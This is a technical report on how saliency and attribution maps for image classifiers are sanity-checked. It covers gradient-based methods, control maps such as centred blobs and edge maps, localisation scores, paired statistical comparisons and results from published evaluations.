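# Sanity checks for saliency maps: trivial baselines, masking tests and randomisation tests

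## What a saliency map claims, and why it has to be tested

A saliency map, which some researchers call an attribution map, marks which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "boat", the map gives each pixel a number for how much it mattered to that label, and software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap over the photograph. Developers use these maps to find out why models make mistakes, and a map over a medical scan could show a doctor which part of the scan led to the model's diagnosis.

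A saliency map can look convincing and still have little to do with the model. Sanity checks are tests for catching such maps. Researchers can compare the map with one drawn without the model, such as a blob in the middle of every image. They can remove the marked pixels and record what happens to the output, or replace the model's weights with random numbers to see whether the map changes. They can also test the map on a model whose evidence they planted during training.

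### From a score to a map

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency method takes the model, the image and a class, and returns a map $E(x)$, which is a list of numbers as long as $x$. Because the class is an input, the maps for "boat" and "person" can differ on the same photograph.

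Suppose the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Then the size of the weight $w_i$ would be a reasonable measure of how much pixel $i$ counts. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from this case and carried it over to deep networks. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score:

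$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient measures how much the score would move if a pixel changed very slightly. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among a pixel's three channels.

Gradient times input multiplies this, entry by entry, with the image itself:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

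Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score, while the gradient alone measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) shows the difference on a linear classifier. The gradient gives the same weights for every image, while the product $x_p w_p$ is the amount that pixel $p$ added to the score. However, a pixel with the value zero is always assigned a contribution of zero, even if the model responds to that pixel being dark.

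Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is appears irrelevant. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, which stands for "nothing present" and is often a black image:

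$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with $x' = 0$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole rise in the output. In general, the entries of the map add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

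Gradient maps of deep networks tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad computes a map for each of $N$ noisy copies of the image and averages them:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Guided backpropagation gets cleaner pictures by altering the calculation. Software computes a gradient backwards, layer by layer, and at each ReLU it normally lets the signal through only if that unit was active. Guided backpropagation also throws away every negative signal:

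$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $R^l$ is the backward signal at that layer. The result is no longer the gradient of the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the result cannot identify evidence against a class.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a small grid of activations $A^k$ for each of many channels $k$. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the score over that grid, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part:

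$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. Software then stretches the result to the size of the image, so the map is coarse. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a brain-scan classifier whose final grid had 8 × 8 cells, and the average pituitary tumour covered less than one cell.

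Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) hands the score itself back through the network. Each unit $j$ shares its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad \sum_p R_p = S_c(x)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to $j$. Nothing gets lost between layers, so the pixels' shares add up to the score. LRP is less of a separate idea than it looks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, according to the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, its common ε-variant reduces to gradient times input.

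Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed:

$$E_{\text{occ}}(p) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ replaced})$$

A patch matters if covering it lowers the score. Somebody still has to decide what goes in the patch.

### The boat and the water

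People judge heatmaps by at least three different properties, often without noticing which one they are using. Plausibility usually means that the heatmap looks sensible to a person, localisation that it covers the object, and faithfulness that it reflects what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) traces the contrast between plausibility and faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

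Localisation is an attractive test because it is easy to score. Annotators draw boxes around objects, and a test such as the pointing game counts the share of maps whose highest point lands inside the annotated object. Researchers have judged saliency maps by localisation from the beginning. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and entered their maps in an object localisation competition, where they reached 46.4% error against 29.9% for the winner. That was a respectable result for a method that finds objects without training on boxes, but treating it as evidence about the model assumes that a classifier recognises an object from the object's own pixels.

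*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a deep network with an older model based on Fisher vectors (statistics of small image patches) on a standard collection of photographs. Both recognised boats fairly well, with an average precision of 77.20% for the network and 70.88% for the Fisher-vector model. LRP maps put most of the network's relevance on the boat, but most of the Fisher-vector model's relevance on the water underneath.

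The pointing game would count a faithful map of the Fisher-vector model as a miss, because the map's highest point is in the water, outside the box. A false map with its highest point on the hull would count as a hit. Anyone who relied on that false map would expect the model to recognise a boat on a trailer, but *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) predicts that such a model would fail in that case.

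The evidence that the model relies on water is itself a saliency map, so it needs testing too. *Analyzing Classifiers* offers some support for its maps, because disturbing image regions in order of relevance lowered the model's scores faster than disturbing them in random order. The evidence for horses is better. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the heat for "horse" concentrated in the lower left corner, on a source tag that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher-vector model's decision weakened sharply, while the deep network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's answer changed from car to horse. These edits show, independently of LRP, that the Fisher-vector model relied on the tag.

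The same problem is harder to settle in medical images. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured the share of a map's total weight that fell inside the annotated tumour, divided by the tumour's share of the image, so a score of 1 means chance. The median was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas, although the two occupy similar areas. Gliomas spread into their surroundings, whereas meningiomas have sharp margins, so the classifier may be using the swelling around gliomas, which lies outside the annotation. If so, the glioma maps score lower because they faithfully show what the classifier uses, but the localisation figures alone cannot confirm this.

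Better localisation need not bring better faithfulness either. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier with the extra objective that its Grad-CAM map should move with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. Localisation, measured by the pointing game, rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. Of three faithfulness scores, all based on removing or restoring pixels, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The pointing-game result was therefore not enough to infer how faithfulness had changed in this experiment. The experiment does not show that faithfulness stayed the same, because it used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, and the faithfulness scores also have weaknesses.

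### No answer key

Nobody can outline the evidence a model used the way an annotator can outline a boat, because even full access to the weights doesn't show which pixels counted. Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty as having $d$ unknown importances and only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many answers fit. A grey image of 100 × 100 pixels, for example, has 10,000 unknowns and one score.

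Extra assumptions narrow the choice, but different assumptions can lead to different attributions. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With (1, 0) as the reference input, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct because each divides up the change in output from a different reference input, so we can only say which feature mattered relative to a chosen reference. Explanations also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

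Experimental results are also hard to interpret. If a researcher blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and the score falls, the map may have found the evidence, or the score might have fallen wherever the holes were because the network had never seen an image with holes in it. If the score doesn't change, the map may be wrong, or the model may be behaving oddly. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a bad method from a bad model or from the effects of the test itself. They turned instead to axioms such as completeness, though Wang and colleagues caution that satisfying the axioms may not be enough to make a map meaningful.

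For this reason, most checks can rule out a method but can't confirm that it is faithful. A researcher picks a property that any faithful map must have, such as depending on the model's weights, and rejects the methods that lack it. But an unfaithful map can have the property too. For example, reversing the ranking in a perfectly faithful map, so that the least important pixel gets the highest number, produces a map that depends on the weights just as much but is wrong about every image. The main exception is testing on models with planted evidence, where the researcher knows part of the answer beforehand.

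### A picture made without any model

Visual inspection, the check most people apply first, is less reliable than it seems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps for the Inception v3 classifier with the output of an edge detector on three images. An edge detector highlights sharp changes in brightness, using no classifier or training data. Its output was still "strikingly similar" to some of the saliency maps, and it also highlighted features that seemed relevant to the predicted class. A viewer who already knows that the answer is "bird" can therefore mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of the prediction.

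Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why this can happen, using a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout an even patch of sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so a line appears in the map, even if the filter is random. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

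However, a map that looks like an edge drawing can still be faithful to the model. *Analyzing Classifiers* found that the deep network's relevance for sheep lay largely along the animal's contour, and if the network recognises sheep by their shape, a faithful map ought to look like an outline. Distinguishing such a map from one that merely traces the image's edges requires intervening on the model. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, the maps from the most edge-like methods, guided backpropagation and its relatives, barely changed.

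The edge picture is a control map, meaning a map made without using the model. Papers often call such a map a "baseline", but they also use that word for two other things. Sarpong and Commey's survey uses it in all three ways. The first is for $x'$ in integrated gradients, which this report calls the reference input. The second is for the blurred image into which one common test inserts pixels step by step. This report calls that image a fill, meaning the material that stands in for missing pixels, whether black, a mean colour, a blur, noise or a generated background. The third is for masking pixels at random, which researchers compare with masking by a saliency map. The random ranking is a control map. The shared name is especially confusing because one black image can be both the reference input of a method and the fill in a test of that method.

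## Comparing a map with one made without the model

A score for a saliency map means little on its own. Suppose the highest point on a method's maps lands on the object in 65% of photographs. That is a good result if a dot in the middle of the frame would land on the object in 30% of them, but a poor one if that figure would be 80%. So researchers also score control maps, made without the model, on the same images and in the same way. If a control map scores as well, the score is no evidence that the method found anything.

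### How to make a control map

The simplest control map gives every pixel a random number. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) draws the numbers from a uniform distribution and averages the results over five such maps per image, which reduces the effect of any one lucky map. That review covers a neighbouring field, where a "saliency map" predicts where people will look in a picture. Control maps are standard in that field, and several of the ideas below come from it.

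In the pointing game, the highest point of a noise map is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its chance of a hit equals the share of the image that the object fills. In a removal test, using a noise map means removing pixels in random order, which shows how far the output falls merely because pixels are missing. A method that beats noise does better than chance, but so do many maps that simply favour the middle of a photograph.

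Most natural images show the objects of interest near the centre, possibly because photographers frame them that way, according to *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*. The centre control exploits this. It can be a plain centred box or a blob that fades from the middle outwards, which *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) describes as a control that involves no learning. Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, give a formula for a square image of $M \times M$ pixels:

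$$C_{i,j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(i-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2+\left(j-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the blob fades. With their values, $M = 224$ and $\sigma = 56$, the blob drops to half its height about 66 pixels from the centre.

The choice of $\sigma$ doesn't affect the pointing game, which uses only the highest point, or a removal test, which uses only the order of the pixels. It also matters little when researchers turn the blob into a box by keeping the pixels above some threshold, because with the right threshold any $\sigma$ can give a centred box of any size. Cole and colleagues point out that $\sigma$ still makes some difference in practice, because their software tries thresholds from a fixed list of 1,000 values and each $\sigma$ turns that list into a different set of boxes. The shape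 of the blob can matter too. People's gaze spreads more widely sideways than up and down, so the software for *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* (Nuthmann, Einhäuser and Schütz, 2017) offers a flattened blob whose vertical variance is 0.45 times the horizontal one.

A centre control is the same for every image. An edge map changes with the image but still ignores the model. A simple edge detector compares the brightness $I$ on either side of each pixel:

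$$G_{i,j} = \sqrt{(I_{i+1,j}-I_{i-1,j})^2 + (I_{i,j+1}-I_{i,j-1})^2}$$

If a method can't beat the edge-map control, its score may come from tracing outlines. Some methods, such as gradient times input, need a closer control because they multiply by the image, which leaves the image itself visible in the map. For this comparison, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by its own edge map, and the result looked very much like a saliency map.

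The last control uses annotations. If $A^{(n)}_{i,j}$ is 1 where annotators marked pixel $(i,j)$ in image $n$ and 0 elsewhere, the average annotation over $N$ images is

$$\bar{A}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A^{(n)}_{i,j}$$

This map shows where the target usually lies. It is harder to beat than a centred blob when the target is usually away from the middle, as lung disease is in a chest X-ray. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) built such maps from their training and validation images and scored them on separate test images, so that the maps did not contain any of the test annotations.

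### What follows from losing, and from winning

Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). They scored each map's overlap with the annotated area by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The average annotation scored 0.142. Four methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did significantly worse, and three, including Grad-CAM, did not differ significantly from it. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better, at 0.224.

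The study had therefore not shown, on this score, that the seven other methods could find a pneumothorax better than someone who marks the same place on every X-ray. A map that loses to the average annotation can still reflect the network's training. The plain gradient lost, but it located the pneumothorax better when Arun and colleagues computed it on the trained network than on a network with random weights.

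A faithful map can also score lower on localisation than one made without the model, as it would for the model that recognised boats by the water. A lower score in a removal test is more worrying because that test measures the model's output, but it may only mean that the experiment was too small or that the output hardly changes whatever one removes.

A method's score can show that it adds something only if it beats the maps made without the model, but beating them isn't enough. XRAI beat the average annotation on two sets of X-rays, yet its maps changed too little when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights. Each control rules out only one other explanation for a good score, whether that is luck, framing, outlines or the usual position of the target, and a method can beat all of them for a reason that no control covers.

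A method can beat the centre control without reflecting the classifier, most obviously by finding objects. Software that outlines whatever stands out from the background, without ever using the classifier, would beat the control easily because it would find off-centre objects. But it would give the same map for a good classifier, a bad one and none at all.

Such software doesn't need to be trained. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, filled a standard image network, ResNet-50, with random weights. They summed the activations of its last layer across channels, kept the cells with above-average sums and drew a box around them. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

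| Photographs | Box around the whole image | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (many kinds of object) | 38.8% | 48.2% | 51.9% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.1% | 41.8% | 44.8% |

The whole-image box ignores the content of the picture, just as the centre control does, and the random network clearly beat it on both collections. Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLU units switch off more often there. In line with this, accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 36.6% when they replaced the ReLUs with the arctangent function. The random network had learned nothing, yet it came within four percentage points of the trained one. To rule out the possibility that a map only finds objects, researchers have to use an object finder as a control, or change the classifier and see whether the map changes with it.

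### A hundred photographs

The overall score can also hide what a method does well. Take 100 photographs in which the object fills a quarter of the frame on average and covers the centre in 70. In the pointing game, a random point hits about 25 objects and the centre control hits 70. Suppose a saliency method hits 65. It beats chance but loses to a dot in the middle of the frame. However, the picture changes if 20 of its hits come from the 30 photographs where the object lies off-centre:

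| | Centre control | Saliency method |
|---|---|---|
| Object covers the centre (70 images) | 70 | 45 |
| Object lies elsewhere (30 images) | 0 | 20 |
| All 100 images | 70 | 65 |

The centre control misses the object in all 30 off-centre images. The method hits 20 of them, while random points would hit seven or eight if those objects also filled a quarter of the frame. The method must therefore be getting information from the individual images, even though it scores lower than the centre control overall. Someone who checked both the method's point and the centre would find the object in 90 of the 100 photographs.

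The method may still have a bias that happens to suit these photographs, such as always pointing low in the frame. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) describes a permutation control that eye-movement researchers use to guard against such biases, in which they score each image with the record of where people looked in a different image. A researcher can run a similar test here by shuffling the method's maps among the photographs. If the method still gets about 65 hits, it was relying on a bias.

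Conversely, a method can beat the centre control while doing worse than random points on the off-centre images. If it hits all 70 centred objects and 2 of the others, it does both, with a score of 72. Comparing only the totals would favour this method over the one that found 20 off-centre objects.

Researchers should split the results by the object's position and by its size, because the two are related. A box that is more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the frame always covers the centre, so a test set full of large objects favours the centre control and any method that points near the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) called the pointing game trivial for images with large dominant objects. It reported a second score for a harder subset, in which the target filled less than a quarter of the image and at least one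 other kind of object was present. On one collection, the centre control fell from 69.5% on the full set to 42.6% on this subset. It is best to fix the groups in advance, since a researcher who tries enough ways of splitting the images will eventually find one that makes the method look good.

Another approach is to build the control into the score. One common score for predictions of where people look is the chance that a map ranks a spot somebody looked at above a spot nobody looked at. In the review of evaluation metrics, a centred blob scored 0.78, almost as much as the 0.80 from using one person's gaze to predict other people's. A "shuffled" version of the score takes its comparison spots from places where people looked in other images, which are also mostly near the centre. On this version, the blob scored 0.51, about what guessing would give, and the single person's gaze scored 0.64.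 However, the shuffled score is also lower for a map that correctly predicts that people look at something in the middle.

Information gain avoids that by measuring how much better a map predicts than the centre control:

$$IG = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Q_i\left[\log_2(\epsilon + P_i) - \log_2(\epsilon + B_i)\right]$$

$P_i$ is the probability the map gives pixel $i$, and $B_i$ is the probability the centre control gives it. $Q_i$ is 1 if somebody looked at the pixel and 0 if not, $N$ is the number of pixels people looked at, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents a logarithm of zero. A map gains one bit if it gives every pixel people looked at twice the control's probability, and nothing if it reproduces the control. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues that the centre control, rather than a uniform map, is the right comparison for measuring what the image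 itself contributes.

Nuthmann and colleagues address the same problem with a regression. They divide each picture into 48 squares and use each square's distance from the centre and the map's average value there to predict whether a person looks at it. The weight on the map's value shows what the map adds after the regression accounts for distance from the centre. A similar regression for objects instead of gaze could credit the first method in the example for its 20 off-centre hits, which can't be seen from the totals.

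### Making the comparison fair

The method and the control must mark equal areas. If one map marks a fifth of the image and the other a twentieth, removing the larger region will usually change the output more, whatever it contains. Ranking the pixels in each map and removing the same number at each step keeps the areas equal. The holes should also have the same shape. Noise scatters tiny holes across the image while a blob makes one large hole, and a network may react to those very differently. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), an audit of heatmaps for a detector of AI-made images, used the same patches and fill for every method and control.

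Next, researchers should compare the two maps image by image. For image $i$, let $s_i$ be the method's score and $c_i$ the control's, and average the differences:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c_i)$$

Pairing the two maps' results on each image helps because the drops in output vary so much between images. For example, removing the method's region might lower the output by 0.60 on one image, compared with 0.50 for the control's region, while on a second image the drops are 0.15 and 0.05. The method's advantage is 0.10 on both images. Comparing the two averages without pairing would make that advantage hard to distinguish from the variation between images.

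A report of an average difference should also include a confidence interval. Across the 100 photographs, the method wins on 20, loses on 25 and ties on 55, so its average difference is −5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to +8 points, so 100 photographs are too few to tell whether this method is worse than the centre control overall.

Intervals come out too narrow if some of the images are near-copies of each other. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited images made from only 217 background photographs, and edits of the same photograph are not independent tests. They therefore used a bootstrap that drew whole scenes at random with replacement, together with every image made from them. They computed the average difference for each draw, repeated this 2,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. This widened the intervals by 4.8% to 63.7% compared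 with treating each edited image as independent. They accepted a method only if the interval for its difference from the best-performing control was entirely above zero, and they called even that rule "necessary and not sufficient".

Testing more methods raises the chance that a useless one clears this bar by luck. If twenty useless methods each had an independent 2.5% chance of clearing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. Arun and colleagues used Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons.

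### When size reverses the result

Careful intervals are no help if the comparison itself mixes different sizes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran into this with circuits, which are parts of a language model's network that supposedly explain how it does a task. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to work out which of two people in a sentence is the one receiving something. Mahale searched for circuits with thousands of combinations of settings that a competent analyst might choose, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about how large it was and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The flip rate is the chance that two combinations lead to different claims:

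$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to claim $c$. A low flip rate means that the analyst's choices matter little. As a control, Mahale drew random circuits with the same numbers of connections as the discovered ones.

| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes pooled | 0.7316 | 0.6774 |
| Only pairs of equal size | 0.2746 | 0.4230 |
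| 10 | 0.4543 | 0.7331 |
| 200 | 0.5122 | 0.6366 |
| 500 | 0.4258 | 0.1421 |
| 2,000 | 0.5714 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, and the two intervals didn't overlap. This was because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so all such circuits lead to the same claim. About 45% of the circuits were that large, which lowered the random flip rate. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable.

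That corrected figure is still an average dominated by small circuits, because circuits with just 10 connections supply more than half of the equal-size pairs. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits are still more stable, but this is like a map always covering the object because it marks the whole image. Mahale studied only one model and one task, so the numbers may not apply to others, but any comparison that pools maps of different sizes is open to the same mistake.

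## Finding the object: scores against a centred blob

The centre control does better on some localisation scores than on others. Some scores use only the map's highest point, while others use all of its values or a box drawn around the strongest ones.

### Four ways to score a map

In the pointing game, the centre control scores a hit on every object that covers the middle of the frame. Gu and Tresp (2020) noted in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* that pointing at the centre was surprisingly accurate, and they made the game harder. They removed the weakest pixels until a chosen percentage of the map's total weight remained, and counted a hit only if all the remaining pixels lay inside the object's box.

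The stricter rule penalises scattered maps, but maps that mark the centre still have an advantage. A control map with all its weight on one central pixel keeps that pixel at every percentage, so it scores exactly as it did in the original game.

The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. It measures the share of the map's weight that falls inside the annotated region $R$:

$$\text{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in R} E_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j} E_{i,j}}$$

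where $E_{i,j}$ is the map's value at pixel $(i,j)$, with negative values set to zero. A uniform map scores the region's share of the image. Dividing by that share gives the lift, the measure that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used for brain tumours.

A centred blob can score much higher than a uniform map. Suppose the object fills a centred square half as wide and half as tall as the frame. A uniform map puts 25% of its weight in that square. A blob whose $\sigma$ is a quarter of the frame's width, the value Cole and colleagues used, puts about 51% there, for a lift of 2. A narrower blob would put nearly all of its weight there. The choice of $\sigma$ can therefore double the blob's score, unlike in the pointing game, so researchers should try several widths.

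This makes published lifts hard to interpret. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found median lifts between 1.02 and 1.72 for their own method and eight others. The annotated boxes covered 44% of the image on average. If every box were a centred square of that size, the same blob would have a lift of about 1.65. Real boxes vary in size and position, so the blob's lift could be quite different. Still, a lift of 1.5 is weak evidence until somebody scores the blob on the same photographs.

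Box overlap takes more steps. Software keeps the pixels whose value is at least some threshold $\tau$, draws the tightest box around each connected patch of them, and compares the result with the annotated box $B$. The overlap, or IoU, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score is the share of the $N$ images in which the overlap reaches a required level $\delta$:

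$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{boxes}(E^{(n)}, \tau), B^{(n)}) \ge \delta\big]$$

Researchers then report the result at the best $\tau$, averaged over $\delta$ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Choosing the best threshold is fairer than fixing one, because methods spread their values differently, but it also gives the centre control the box size that best suits the dataset.

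A box of roughly the right size can pass without being well placed. If the control's box and the object's box both measure 60% of the frame in each direction, and the object sits a tenth of the frame's width off-centre, the overlap is 0.71, which passes at all three levels. If the object sits a fifth of the width off-centre, the overlap is 0.5, which passes at two levels. The control fails when objects vary in size, because it has to use the same box for every photograph. If an object measures 20% of the frame in each direction, its overlap with that 60% box is at most 0.11.

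Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, at first drew a box only around the largest patch, which assumes that the object is usually large. They later changed the score to count whichever box fits best. This also has a drawback, since a map that breaks into five patches produces five candidate boxes while the centre control produces only one.

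Pixel average precision needs an outline of the object instead of a box. At each threshold, precision is the share of the marked pixels that belong to objects, and recall is the share of the objects' pixels that the map marks. The score adds up precision as the threshold falls and recall grows:

$$\text{PxAP} = \sum_l \text{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{PxRec}(\tau_l) - \text{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big)$$

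A random map has about the same precision at every threshold, equal to the share of all pixels that belong to objects, so its score also equals that share. The centred blob scores higher without tracing any outline because it marks the middle of the image first, where a larger share of pixels belongs to objects.

### How much better than the blob?

The centre control was part of a large re-evaluation of weakly supervised localisation. In this field, researchers train a classifier on labels alone, such as "bird", and then use its saliency maps to find the bird. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It works on networks that average their last grid of activations just before the final layer:

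$$S_c(x) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_d W_{cd}\, g_{d,i,j}(x) \Big)$$

Here $g_{d,i,j}$ is the activation of channel $d$ in cell $(i,j)$ of an $H \times W$ grid, and $W_{cd}$ is the final layer's weight from channel $d$ to class $c$. The sum in brackets is the CAM map, so the class score is the map's average.

Later papers reported large improvements over CAM. Published accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this came from tuning. A method that learns without boxes still needs some boxes to choose its settings, and researchers had obtained them in different ways, sometimes by checking results on the test images.

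They therefore divided each collection into three parts. They trained on the first, which had only labels. They tuned on the second, which had boxes or outlines and contained 10,000 images for ImageNet, 1,000 for CUB and 2,500 for a third collection, OpenImages. They used the third part for the final test. For each method on each network, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and used the one that did best on the tuning images in the final test.

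The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, reports these averages over three networks. The ImageNet figures measure box overlap, and the others measure pixel average precision.

| Photographs | Centre control | CAM | Trained on the tuning annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.9 | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 55.9 | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| OpenImages | 46.7 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

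CAM beat the centre control by 13 to 15 points on every collection, so its score did not come only from objects tending to be near the centre of the image. Still, the control reached more than three quarters of CAM's score without using the image content. None of the five later methods tested on all three collections beat CAM by more than 0.2 points on any of them.

The last column is for a network the team trained directly on the tuning set's annotations. It found objects better than CAM did, although it explains nothing about any classifier.

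CAM's lead depended on good settings. On CUB, with one of the networks and randomly chosen settings, CAM scored 45.0% on box overlap, while the centre control scored 54.4%. One reason is that most of the birds are in the middle of the frame. The paper also suggests that CUB makes localisation hard to learn because every image contains a bird. A classifier that only has to tell species apart can rely on a few parts of the bird, so its map covers too little of the body. Adding pictures without birds might help. The random settings probably contributed too, since some learning rates were so low that the network hardly trained and others so high that training failed.

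The journal version also scored several gradient-based saliency methods on OpenImages, after blurring their maps to make them less speckled. The centre control's 46.7 can be set beside them:

| Method | VGG | Inception | ResNet | Printed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| Gradient | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
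| Centre control | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | 43.2 | 47.8 | 43.7 | 44.9 |
| SmoothGrad, gradient | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 44.4 |

Both SmoothGrad variants averaged less than the centred blob. This result is clear enough for the version built on guided backpropagation, but less certain for the one built on the plain gradient, because that one beat the blob on two of the three networks. Its printed mean is also wrong, since the three entries average 45.7. The paper's text gives 49.6, which would put this version above the blob.

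SmoothGrad doesn't always harm localisation either. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared saliency methods on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. On all three networks tested, SmoothGrad put more of its weight inside the object than the plain gradient did. The two studies used different photographs, scores and map processing, so it is hard to say which of these caused their results to differ.

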